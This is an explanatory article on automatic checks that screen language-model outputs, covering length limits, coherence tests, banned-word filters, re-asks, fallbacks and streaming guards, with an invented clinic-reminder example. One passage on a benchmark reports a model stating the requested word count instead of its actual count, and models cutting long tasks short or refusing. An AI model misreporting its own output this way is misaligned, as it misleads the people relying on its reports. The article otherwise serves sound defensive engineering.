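# Automatic checks and regeneration for language model outputs: length limits, coherence checks and restricted-term filters as safety guardrails

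## What a validation and regeneration loop is

A validation and regeneration loop is software that checks a language model's output before people read it. It tests each text against a set of rules and releases only the texts that pass. If a text fails, the model usually writes another. Developers use such loops in chatbots, health apps and programming tools, and tend to call them guardrails, a loose term for any mechanism outside the model that limits its output. Three kinds of rule are especially common: a limit on length, a test for garbled or repetitive text, and a list of words that may not appear. Simple versions of all three take very little computing power. How much they improve safety depends on which errors they can detect.

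Security specialists treat a missing output check as a defect in itself. *CWE-1426*, a July 2024 entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses kept by MITRE, an American non-profit, covers products that call a generative model and do not adequately validate its output against their security, content or privacy policy. The entry warns that developers may rely on input filters and the model's own training because they overestimate how well these work.

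### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning probabilities at each step to the tokens that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "so long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. In a procedure called sampling, the software picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and repeats the calculation on the longer text. With these probabilities, two runs from the same prompt pick the same first word only about one time in three, and once the runs differ, the probabilities for later words differ too.

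A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable. But the graphics processors that run the model carry out many operations in parallel, and small numerical differences arise in the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these differences on several processors and found them significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, do not offer the temperature setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same job, writing test cases for 43 requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

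This variation means that regenerating a bad text may produce a good one. It also means that a prompt that produced a good text yesterday may produce a bad one today.

Developers write rules into the prompt, but models don't always follow them. *Grounded Inference* (2026) describes models as operating by "suggestion rather than command". When *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) asked models for an exact number of words, they complied about half the time. Rewording the request as a prohibition, such as "Use no word count except N", lowered compliance by 12 to 31 percentage points, depending on the form. An upper limit is easier to meet than an exact count, but models still exceed it sometimes. In *Behavioral Nudging With Generative AI for Content Development in SMS Health Care Interventions*, a 2024 case study, 1,034 of 1,150 generated health messages kept to 160 characters,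 although the average message had only 119. Adding more instructions creates another problem, described in the title of *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026).

In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, prefers an independent system that inspects the output, because neither training nor a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation) guarantees a model's behaviour. Improper output handling is still among the ten risks in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

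However, not every rule needs a check in code. *Scriptorium* (2026) describes a library search platform with seven AI agents, each with a length limit in its prompt. For five of them, the designers rely on the prompt alone. The other two feed clickable buttons that would break on malformed input, so code also cuts their search queries to seven words. The designers' principle is that a limit needs enforcement if exceeding it would break the interface, but the prompt is enough if exceeding it would only annoy a reader.

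### The loop in order

A draft is a model output that the system has not yet released. A check is an automatic test that a draft passes or fails. A rule-based check is ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same text.

1. The model generates a draft from the prompt.
2. The software runs every check on the draft.
3. If the draft passes them all, the software releases it. If any check fails, the software takes some action that the developer chose in advance, most often regeneration, which means having the model produce a new draft.
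4. The new draft goes through the same checks. The loop ends when a draft passes or when the retry budget, the largest number of drafts the loop may produce, runs out. In the second case the user receives a fallback, such as a fixed message, a refusal or a reply from a human.

Regeneration can be a blind retry, in which the model receives only the original prompt again, or a re-ask, in which it also receives the failed draft and the reason it failed. Guardrails AI, a widely known toolkit for building such loops, supports re-asks. *Safeguarding large language models* describes how the toolkit detects an error, writes a corrective prompt, has the model try again and re-checks the result. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, cautions that the model can correct its error after such feedback but is not certain to. It adds that each retry uses time, tokens and money, which is why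 the loop has a retry budget.

Aalto University's *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, a chapter from a programming course, calls this logic ordinary software engineering and advises students to validate whatever later code depends on. It also distinguishes between failures that may need different responses. A dropped network connection may justify sending the same request again, while a well-formed but poor answer may call for a fallback or a question to the user. Developers need to design the fallback before the first failure, because improvised behaviour tends to be inconsistent and hard to explain.

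### What the three kinds of rule measure

*PROMPTEVALS* (2025), a dataset of tests for commercial language-model applications, sorts requirements on output into ten types, including length, excluded terms, staying on topic and staying truthful. Code can check length or excluded terms in a millisecond by comparing the text with a number or a word list, but it has no comparable test for truth.

Length rules guard against text that runs on too long or gets cut off. A model sometimes fails to stop, which wastes money and can overflow the display the text was meant for. It can also reach the developer's output limit and break off mid-sentence, perhaps just before a warning that belonged at the end. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which has a model write short cultural norms as guidance for another model, limits the generator to 384 tokens and rejects any output that reaches the limit unfinished. On two of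 its test sets, the second model receives the original request without added guidance after such a rejection.

Coherence checks guard against gibberish, repetition and off-topic text. The simplest ones count repeated phrases. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a more elaborate check, used in an assistant that answers questions from railway documents. The software converts the answer and the passages it draws on into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It rejects the answer if the average similarity falls below a threshold. The designers intend this to stop both invented and irrelevant answers. It should work better against irrelevant ones, since an answer can use the same words as a passage and still contradict it.

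Restricted-term rules guard against abuse, disclosure of confidential names and, in medicine, statements that only a clinician should make. RENEW, the coaching system in *A Beginner's Guide to Applying Large Language Models in Behavioral Interventions*, flags specific dosage recommendations and diagnostic statements. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2023 trial by the makers of the mental-health app Woebot. The developers prompted the model not to diagnose or give medical advice, then used code to check each reply's format and search it for banned words before releasing it.

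Each rule checks for a proxy, a property of the text that is easy to compute and tends to accompany the harm. Repetition is a good proxy for a broken message, because a message that repeats one sentence forty times is almost certainly broken. The word "dose" is a weaker proxy for dosage advice, because advice such as "Take two of the white ones tonight" contains no term that a developer would think to ban.

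### An invented example: a clinic's reminders

Suppose a clinic has a language model write text-message reminders for its patients. The prompt contains the booking and asks for a short, friendly text without medical content. Each draft must then pass three rule-based checks. It may have at most 300 characters, may not repeat any run of four words, and may not contain any word from a list of diagnostic and dosage terms that includes "diagnosis", "diabetes", "dose" and "mg". The retry budget is three drafts. If all three fail, the patient receives a fixed fallback message asking them to ring reception. One patient, Maria, has an appointment on Thursday 14 May at 9:20.

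| Draft | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Hello Maria, this is a friendly reminder from Hill Street Clinic that we look forward to seeing you on Thursday 14 May at 9:20. Parking behind the building fills up early, so allow a little extra time. The number 12 bus stops outside, the café on the ground floor opens at eight, and our reception team will gladly help with anything else you need on the day. | Fails on length (359 characters) |
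| Hi Maria, your appointment is on Thursday 14 May at 9:20. Please arrive ten minutes early. | Fails on coherence |
| Hi Maria, see you on Thursday 14 May at 9:20 for your diabetes check. Please take your usual dose beforehand. | Fails on restricted terms ("diabetes", "dose") |
| Hi Maria, a reminder of your appointment at Hill Street Clinic on Tuesday 12 May at 9:20. Please arrive ten minutes early. Reply CHANGE to pick another time. | Passes all three |

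The last draft sends Maria to the clinic two days early. It is also the only one of the four that she would receive.

A false accept is a bad draft that passes the checks. Some papers call it a false positive of the verifier, which is another word for the check. A false reject is an acceptable draft that fails. For example, the clinic's checks would reject a correct reminder that ended with "This message is not a diagnosis", because "diagnosis" is a banned word. The Tuesday draft contains a subtle error, which is a fault in meaning, fact or judgement that doesn't show up in what the checks measure. The message has 157 characters with the wrong day and date and would have 158 with the right ones, and the repetition and banned-word counts are the same in both versions.

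False accepts and subtle errors overlap but are not the same. A draft that mentions "diabtes" is also a false accept, but the clinic can fix that problem by adding the misspelling to the list. No addition to the list would help with the Tuesday draft. A larger retry budget would not help either, because the draft passes on the first attempt and the loop never requests another.

A fourth check could compare the draft with Maria's booking, which the clinic holds, and require the words "Thursday 14 May". *Project Hermes* (2026) uses this kind of check in a system that asks people about possible symptoms. A model rephrases a fixed question, and code confirms that the key symptom terms are still there. If they are not, the person gets the question in its original wording. The method suits facts that the developer can write down beforehand as exact strings. A free-form reply to a patient's letter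 is harder to check. The checker in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) is itself a language model, which reads the draft alongside the patient's message, the last clinical note and the earlier correspondence.

Some designers of medical software give the model less to write. The telemedicine service that Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) describe in *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation...* sends appointment reminders from fixed templates. Language models helped draft the templates, and clinicians and staff reviewed them, but no model writes a new message for each patient. Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, uses the model only to write the explanation that accompanies a hospital alert, tests each explanation for structure and factual grounding, and substitutes a fixed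 template if it fails. He adds that nobody has yet evaluated the quality of the explanations in prospective use.

### Origins in chatbots

Filters of this sort are older than the current generation of models. Several teams competing for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for conversational programs, built their entries on neural networks that often repeated themselves or said something offensive. *Viola* (Cho, Shbita et al., 2021) describes one such program. It gathered candidate replies from many generators at once, including five parallel calls to a single model that returned a different answer each time. Guardrails then removed the unsuitable candidates, and a ranking model chose among the rest. Viola generated its alternatives before checking any of them, whereas a present-day loop writes a second draft only after the first fails.

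One guardrail counted repeated word sequences and discarded replies above a threshold. Another compared each candidate reply with what Viola had already said. A third removed claims that could not be true of a program, such as having just bought groceries for dinner. The team used a trained classifier to detect offensive language, but had to replace the one Amazon supplied because it wrongly rejected too many sentences, such as "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart".

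To train the ranking model, annotators read some 60,000 candidate replies that had passed the filters and labelled each one good or bad. They assumed that every reply was factually correct. The ranking model had no comprehensive source to check facts against, so Cho and colleagues left fact-checking to the reply generators or to additional guardrails.

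## What happens after a check fails

When a draft fails a check, the software can request another draft, change the text itself, withhold it or pass the problem to a person. Guardrails AI lets developers choose among seven actions for each check. Its *OnFail Actions* shows what each one does to the same output, "damn you!", when the check bans the word "damn".

| Action | What the software does | Result for "damn you!" |
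|---|---|---|
| reask | Sends the model an error message and requests another draft | A new draft |
| fix | Changes the text according to a rule | "you!" |
| fix_reask | Applies the fix, checks the result and re-asks only if it fails | "you!" |
| filter | Drops the failing field of a structured output and keeps the others | Nothing, since there is no other field |
| refrain | Withholds the whole output | Nothing |
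| noop | Records the failure and releases the text unchanged | "damn you!" |
| exception | Stops and signals an error to the surrounding program | An error |

Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* lists noop as the default action. If a developer installs a check without choosing an action, Guardrails records each text that fails but still passes it to users.

### Asking the model again

A blind retry relies on chance to produce a better draft. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models imitate random draws, used up to five blind retries whenever a model returned an empty, malformed or out-of-range answer. In its "Realworld" category, the small model Llama-3.2-1B needed at least one retry on 68.6% of calls, while GPT-5.4 needed none. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a strong model, needed retries on 10.9% of calls in the text and code tasks, apparently because of how it formatted its answers.

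Retrying with the same prompt suits random failures. If something in the prompt causes the fault, the next draft will probably contain it too. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a request stopped by its safety system will usually fail again on the same model, and recommends sending it to a different one.

A re-ask gives the model more information. For example, Instructor is a Python library that gets models to return data in labelled fields. The code in its *Validation and Reasking* appends the failed answer to the conversation, followed by a message that lists the errors and asks for a correction. Suppose a check requires a full name and the model returns "Jason". The error message includes the field name, the rule ("Name must contain a space") and the value that failed.

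Those details show the model where the fault is and what would pass, which a message like "Invalid output" does not. For the clinic's first draft, a useful message would be "The text has 359 characters and the limit is 300. Remove at least 59." Longer messages use more tokens, so Instructor also provides a function that removes the web link that its checking library adds to each error.

A re-ask can produce output that passes the check but doesn't give the user what they asked for. In one of Guardrails AI's own examples, the prompt asks for a made-up person with an email address, and a check rejects personal data. After one re-ask, the model returns a profile that passes, with the placeholder PERSON as the name and EMAIL_ADDRESS as the email address.

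*Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in a deployed assistant that builds playlists from written requests on NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service. If a search finds too few suitable songs, a model diagnoses the cause and suggests a revision for the next search. For "niche Icelandic post-punk", the first search found three songs. The model suggested widening Iceland to the Nordic countries and adding alternative rock, and the second search found 42. Another user wanted slow 1960s rock in Mongolian by female singers. The first search found nothing, and the second found 20 tracks of Mongolian-flavoured rock by ignoring the decade, language, singer and tempo.

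The team audited the sessions that the loop had recovered and found that 23% had lost part of what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues argue that a playlist on roughly the right theme is more useful than an empty one. That seems right for music, but a clinic could not accept an appointment date that was only roughly right.

### Changing the text by code

Code can repair a failed draft by applying a rule, without calling the model again. This works well when the developer knows a suitable replacement in advance. For example, Guardrails AI's personal-data check can replace the name in "my name is John Doe" with a placeholder, and the sentence remains readable. Developers using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails can also mask the offending content, or they can block it and show a fixed message, as described in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

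Deleting a word is riskier because it can leave a sentence incomplete. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for removing vulgar language. The simplest method, which deletes every word on a list, turned "and nobody gave a sh*t." into "and nobody gave a ." GPT-4 rewrote the same text as "and nobody cared."

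Automatic scoring hardly registers the damage done by deleting a word, because the sentence is still very similar to the original. Dementieva and colleagues combined a toxicity classifier's output with measures of similarity to the original and to a human rewrite. Deletion scored 0.447 in English, close to the 0.475 of GPT-4 prompted with examples, and in Arabic it beat every other automatic method. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also found deletion a strong baseline in Tatar, partly because commercial language models changed too much of the text. Human rewriters did better than all the automatic methods.

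Deletion can also leave a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. Suppose the clinic bans "diabetic" and its code removes any word that contains it. "Breakfast is fine for non-diabetic patients" becomes "Breakfast is fine for patients". A diabetic patient would receive the opposite of the intended advice, and the edited message would pass the check that the original failed.

Dropping a field avoids broken sentences, provided the remaining fields make sense on their own. If the clinic's model returned the appointment time and a note to the patient separately, the software could drop a note that mentioned a dose and still send the time. But if one field read "you may eat breakfast" and another read "unless you are having a blood test", dropping the second would be dangerous.

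The model can also rewrite only the part that failed. *ContractRL* (2026) trains a model to patch faulty tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. In a fixed test environment, patching used 34.6 output tokens, compared with 138.9 for regenerating the whole call. It also roughly halved the 95th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 5% of cases exceed, and succeeded slightly more often (93.1% of cases, compared with 90.3%).

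### Stopping or handing over

A refusal discards the draft and returns either nothing or a fixed message. An exception also stops the release, but it passes the error to the developer's code, which decides what to do. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends re-asks and fixes for simple uses and exceptions as applications grow more complex. The toolkit attaches an action to each check, so a draft that fails two checks can call for two different actions. With exceptions, the clinic could write one piece of code that re-asks when a reminder is too long but sends any reminder with a diagnostic term to a nurse.

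OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to hand the task to a person once the software exceeds its retry limit. It also recommends human oversight for high-risk actions, such as large refunds, even if nothing has failed. The person who takes over will need the original request, the failed drafts and the reasons they failed.

A check can crash, for example because a service it depends on is down. By default, Mend's guardrails library lets the request continue and does not count the crash as a safety violation. In strict mode, it raises an error so the developer can stop the release. The default keeps the application running during an outage but lets unchecked text through, so strict mode is safer for medical messages.

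### The loop in pseudocode

This version uses re-asks and a retry budget of three drafts.

```
BUDGET = 3
draft = model(prompt)

for attempt from 1 to BUDGET:
    failures = cheap_checks(draft)
    if failures is empty:
        failures = slow_checks(draft)
    log(attempt, draft, failures)
    if failures is empty:
        return draft
    if attempt < BUDGET:
        draft = model(prompt, draft, error_message(failures))

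return fallback
```

To use blind retries, the developer would replace the second call to the model with `model(prompt)`. Code that repairs the output would go in the same place, and the repaired text would then go through every check again.

Every check has to run again after a change, because a change that satisfies one rule may break another. If the clinic's software replaced "dose" with "the amount your doctor prescribed", a 280-character reminder would grow to 309 characters and fail the length check. This is why the fix_reask action includes a recheck. Rerunning the checks can't detect damage that none of them measures, so "you!" comes back as a valid result.

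Fast checks go first so that slow ones don't run on text that a fast check would reject. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed two rule-based guardrails for systems of several cooperating models. The guardrails took between 0.1 and 0.26 milliseconds on average, and less than half a millisecond in 99% of calls. In Melo, deciding to accept a good list of songs takes almost no time, while the model call that diagnoses a bad one takes a median of 6.4 seconds. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* lets developers arrange checks in such a sequence, for example a fast filter followed by a stricter one, and choose at each step whether to continue, block, allow or send a custom response.

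It makes sense to run all the checks that take almost no compute even after one has failed, because the error message can then list every fault at once. If the software stopped at the first failure, the model might correct the length in its second draft but keep a banned word that the first error message hadn't mentioned.

Developers can use the log to see which checks fail most often and whether the failed drafts were bad. Guardrails AI records each failure in a history, and Instructor keeps the failed attempts and passes them to later re-asks. These logs may contain the personal data that a check kept from the user, so they need protection too.

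### Retry budgets, time and tokens

Without a retry limit, one difficult request can keep a loop running indefinitely. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) had models write wrong solutions with a specified type of error, and at first allowed unlimited retries. In 3.6% of cases the system needed more than five attempts. Weaker models often produced near-copies of the failed draft until one happened to pass. The researchers considered unlimited retries impractical at scale and set a limit of five attempts for the next stage.

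Instructor's *Retry Logic with Tenacity* suggests two or three attempts for validation errors. Setting `max_retries=2` allows three attempts, since the first is not a retry. Developers can also limit tokens or time, but Instructor checks these limits only between attempts and does not interrupt one in progress. It handles retries for dropped connections and overloaded servers separately. If the first request hits a rate limit, the second returns an invalid answer, the third hits a server error and the fourth succeeds, Instructor counts two attempts.

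Each extra draft adds roughly the time needed to write it. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) measured about 115 output tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 244 for its smaller Haiku 5.5. The table gives running totals for an example with a 500-token prompt, 300-token drafts and 50-token error messages, counting both the tokens sent to the model and those it writes.

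| Drafts | Time, Opus 5.5 | Time, Haiku 5.5 | Tokens, blind retry | Tokens, re-ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 s | 1.2 s | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 5.2 s | 2.5 s | 1,600 | 1,950 |
| 3 | 7.8 s | 3.7 s | 2,400 | 3,450 |

Re-asks use more tokens because the conversation grows. The second call sends 850 tokens (the prompt, the first draft and an error message), and the third sends 1,200.

The average number of drafts can still be low. If one draft in ten fails, and each failure is independent of the last, a limit of three drafts gives an average of 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 drafts per request. One request in a hundred needs the third draft, and one in a thousand ends in the fallback.

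Real failures are not independent, because some requests are harder than others. Wang and colleagues tested Melo on 298 queries, chosen to include many difficult ones. The loop retried in 5.8% of sessions, and 40.9% of those sessions still failed after two rounds. A session without a retry normally takes 26 seconds, and sessions with one took 15.9 seconds longer at the median. The median over all queries was 4.1 seconds higher with retries switched on. Retries in 5.8% of sessions can hardly move a median that far, so part of the difference probably came from variation between runs.

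### Streaming and withdrawn text

Many applications stream their output, displaying each word as the model writes it. A check on the complete text can only run after the model writes the last word. If the application holds the text until then, a 2,000-token answer would leave the user looking at an empty screen for about 17 seconds at the speed measured for Opus 5.5.

The conflict is worse if the loop regenerates, because the second draft would replace words that the user has already read. Guardrails AI's documentation lists only noop and exception as compatible with streaming, although *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails*, also from Guardrails AI, describes a way to apply fixes to streamed text.

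OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a trade-off between safety and speed. By default, its guardrails library completes every check before it shows any text. In streaming mode, the checks run while the text appears, so prohibited content may be visible briefly. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar option in which the warning may arrive up to about 1,000 characters late, and the application has to remove what it has already shown. The clinic's reminders have at most 300 characters, so a patient could read a whole message before any warning arrived.

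AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which the service holds back one or more chunks of text, checks them and then releases them. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and says that chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but may miss violations that run across a boundary. NVIDIA's software carries over the last 50 tokens to catch some of these violations. However, its example configuration sends tokens to the user before checking them, and NVIDIA acknowledges that objectionable text may already have reached the user when a check fails.

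*SentGuard* (2026) uses a trained guard to check the text so far while the model writes the next sentence, and users see only sentences that have passed. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that a trained monitor needed only the first 18% of tokens, on average, to achieve at least 95% of the performance of monitors that read the whole response. Early judgement is less useful for rules about the complete text, because a monitor cannot confirm from the first fifth of a message that the last line will contain the clinic's phone number.

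Melo partly avoids the problem by running its check earlier. It tests the list of songs before the model writes the playlist's description, and streams the result only after the list passes.

Fortune (2025) reported that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, when asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre, began to display an answer, then deleted it and showed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The German broadcaster DW saw an answer about Taiwan disappear within seconds. These deletions were political censorship, but a safety filter that removed text after display would look the same to the user. It would also act too late for anyone who had already read the text or taken a screenshot.

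A streamed response can also stop partway through. In Anthropic's example, a response ends after "Hello.." with a code that marks it as a refusal. The developer has to check for the code and write a message for the user. Because the response counts as successful, monitoring that looks only for errors will miss it. According to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, an earlier version of the same guidance, the developer also pays for the tokens written before the refusal.

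### Designing the fallback

The fallback has to work when everything else has failed, so a text written in advance is safer than one more draft from the model. The fallback should also do as much of the original job as possible. The clinic's message asking patients to ring reception leaves out the appointment time. A better fallback would be a fixed template that ordinary code fills in with the date and time from Maria's booking. When Melo runs out of retries, it returns the songs it has found and an explanation.

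Wording affects how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate chatbot responses to potentially harmful requests. Partial answers, which gave general information without actionable details, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But the researchers deliberately made these answers vague, with no indication that anything was missing. Participants also preferred full answers when the study had given them a malicious motive, so their approval is weak evidence of safety. A patient who receives an incomplete reminder needs to know that it is incomplete and whom to call.

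## Length limits

A length limit is the simplest of the three common rules, but the developer has to choose what to count, and a draft can pass or fail depending on that choice.

### Characters, words, tokens and sentences

Suppose the clinic's model writes "Please don't eat before your blood test. Dr. Shah will call you."

| Unit | What the code counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Letters, spaces and punctuation marks | 64 |
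| Words | Pieces between spaces | 12 |
| Tokens | Pieces from the model's vocabulary, here one that splits "don't" in two and separates full stops | 16 |
| Sentences | Full stops | 3 |

Code that treats every period as the end of a sentence can miscount a message containing "Dr.", finding three sentences where a reader sees two and rejecting the message under a two-sentence limit. Token counts vary between model families because their vocabularies differ. Word counts also depend on a convention. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* splits text at spaces, so "follow-up" is one word and "follow up" is two. Under the same rule, a whole Chinese sentence would count as one word because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

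The right unit depends on the purpose of the limit. A standard text message holds 160 characters, or 70 if it includes an emoji, so the clinic should count characters. Providers usually charge by the token, so a limit on spending should use tokens.

### Requests, caps and checks

Developers can control length in three ways. A length request is an instruction in the prompt, such as "Use at most 50 words". A token cap is a setting that stops the model once it has written a given number of tokens. The model normally has no information about the cap, so it can't plan its text to fit. A length check measures the finished draft and rejects it if it is too long.

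Of the three methods, only the cap guarantees a maximum length and stops an overlong draft from using more tokens. A check rejects a draft only after the developer has paid for it. But a cap often leaves the text unfinished, while a check with regeneration can produce a complete one.

The three work best together if the cap is well above the limit. At about four characters per token, as in the example, the clinic's limit of 300 characters is roughly 75 tokens. If the clinic set its cap at 75 tokens, the software would cut many overlong drafts to about the permitted length, and the fragments could pass the length check. With a cap of 200 tokens, a slightly overlong draft would arrive complete and fail the check, and the model could then write a shorter one.

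### Text that breaks off

A length cap can cut off a closing warning, and it can also change the meaning of the text that remains. If the model is writing "You can take your tablets as usual, but not on the morning of the test" and the cap stops it after "usual", the advice the patient receives for that morning is the opposite of what was intended.

Software can detect a truncated response in two ways. The more reliable way is to read the stop reason, a code that most commercial interfaces return with each response to show whether the model ended the text itself or reached the cap. Software can also look for missing punctuation at the end, but that test wrongly rejects a complete message signed "Hill Street Clinic" and wrongly accepts "Take your tablets as usual." when the cap has removed a second sentence beginning "Do not".

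A length limit can cut off a large share of a model's outputs. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) asked nine models that accept images to critique 1,227 photographs from an online forum, with three critiques per photograph. The main prompt asked for 50 to 150 words, and the software capped each critique at 200 tokens. Three small open models often hit the cap and stopped mid-sentence: Llama-3.2-11B-Vision in 21.2% of critiques, LLaVA-OneVision-7B in 37.5% and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B in 92.1%. Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 always kept to the word range and almost never stopped early.

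A word count would have missed many of the critiques that appeared to be cut off. LLaVA-1.6 kept to the requested range in 49.6% of its critiques, but 92.1% had no final punctuation, so at least 41.7% were within the range but lacked it. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, omitted the final punctuation in 12.9% of its critiques, although 98.5% were within the range. The study identified cut-offs by punctuation alone, so some of the critiques it counted may have been complete.

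A provider's content filter, like a token cap, can cut an output short. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models write military planning briefs. The provider's content filter ended nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs mid-sentence, without a refusal message. The model's shortest output had 101 words, far below the limit of 3,000. A maximum length can't catch such a fragment, but a minimum length or a check of the stop reason might.

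Cutting off an output is especially harmful when the most important part comes last. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on school mathematics problems, with solutions averaging about 200 tokens. The model solved about 6% of the problems when its solutions were cut off at a fixed limit, and about 63% when a second model steered its choice of words towards shorter solutions. The researchers counted every cut solution as wrong, which is fair for problems whose answer usually comes at the end.

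### Why models miscount

Ordinary code can count the words in a text exactly. A language model has no such counter and reads and writes tokens, which don't correspond one-to-one with words, so it has to estimate the length of its text while deciding what to write.

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, gave 11 models short sentences and asked for their length. The models counted Chinese characters correctly 99% of the time when there was one character, 60% when there were five and 10% when there were ten. Their accuracy at counting English words also fell quickly for sentences longer than two words.

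Training can improve a model's control over length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) rewarded four small models for writing texts close to a requested length, and also trained them to count the words in what they had just written. Scores on three tests of length control rose by an average of 20.92 points, while scores on general tests fell by 1.45 points. The researchers argue that the models had lacked an internal sense of length. The counting exercise seems to help, but the best training method without it came within 4.59 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on it.

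Developers should do the counting in code, because a model's statement that its message has 50 words is also generated text and may be wrong.

### How closely models follow a length request

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest test of length requests, run on 26 models. Its 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, cover question answering, summaries, reasoning and creative writing. Each task appears with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three kinds of request ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for a total of 10,800 prompts.

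The benchmark calculates the deviation *d* by subtracting the requested length from the actual length and dividing the result by the requested length. For "equal to" requests, the score is 100 × e^(−2*d*) if the text is too long and 100 × e^(5*d*) if it is too short. A text that is 10% too long scores about 82, and one that is 10% too short scores about 61. The designers penalise short texts more heavily because a user can delete surplus words.

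The models had difficulty meeting exact length targets. Only three reached an average score of 60, led by OpenAI's o3-mini with 75.4, and no model consistently scored above 40 on targets of 4,096 words or more. Upper limits were much easier, partly because a text that stops far too early still satisfies them, and 19 of the 26 models scored above 90. When the target was 8,192 words, the models ended early, refused or used a similar evasion in more than 10% of cases on average.

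The researchers also asked each model to add a word count to its text. Models typically wrote too much for short targets and reported too low a count, and did the reverse for long ones. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the instruction, however much it had written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason before answering, drafted a text, counted its words and revised it. This helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones.

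The models in LIFEBench date from 2025 or earlier. The planning briefs in *MA-Bench* provide a more recent test. Every model's prompt stated the 3,000-word limit, and 13 of the 20 models exceeded it at least once.

| Model | Briefs over 3,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23 of 30 | 3,315 |
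| Kimi K3 | 10 of 30 | 2,819 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 30 | 1,663 |

How well a model did the task didn't reliably predict whether it stayed within the limit. Muse Spark 1.3 wrote the best briefs but usually exceeded 3,000 words, while Gemma 4 31B wrote the worst and never exceeded that length. A developer who changes models can't assume that the new one will stay within the old limit, even if it is better at everything else.

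The unit in the request matters too. *Length Value Model* adapts LIFEBench to tokens, with targets from 32 to 1,024. On exact targets, Claude Opus 4.6 missed by an average of 66% and GPT-5.4 by 135%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 on "at least" requests but only 51.5 on "at most", which means it wrote too much. Processing text as tokens evidently doesn't enable a model to count them. It makes more sense to request a length in words or sentences and use tokens only for the cap.

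A word range is easier to meet than an exact word count. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, six models kept to a range of 8 to 12 words in 89.4% of answers. In a similar test with exact counts, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 80.7% of answers and GPT-5.5 in 58.3%. When the prompt put the number at the end of the instruction, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell to 35.7%, while GPT-5.5's hardly changed.

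Developers can also ask for shorter outputs than the limit allows. When Ghiasvand and colleagues asked for 30 to 60 words instead of 50 to 150, LLaVA-OneVision's average fell from 143 words to 78, which was above the new range but well within the original one. The clinic could ask for 200 characters and reject only drafts above 300.

### Counting down in the text

Xie and Lee found a way to get exact lengths from a prompt alone. Their method, CAPEL, has the model write a number before each word, starting at the target and counting down to zero. A five-word reminder would look like this, with the numbers in brackets:

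(5) Your (4) appointment (3) is (2) on (1) Thursday. (0)

If the model writes a countdown number with each word, it does not have to keep count of the words it has written, because the last number shows how many remain. Software then removes the numbers. The text needs at least twice as many tokens as usual, and the user would see the numbers if the removal failed.

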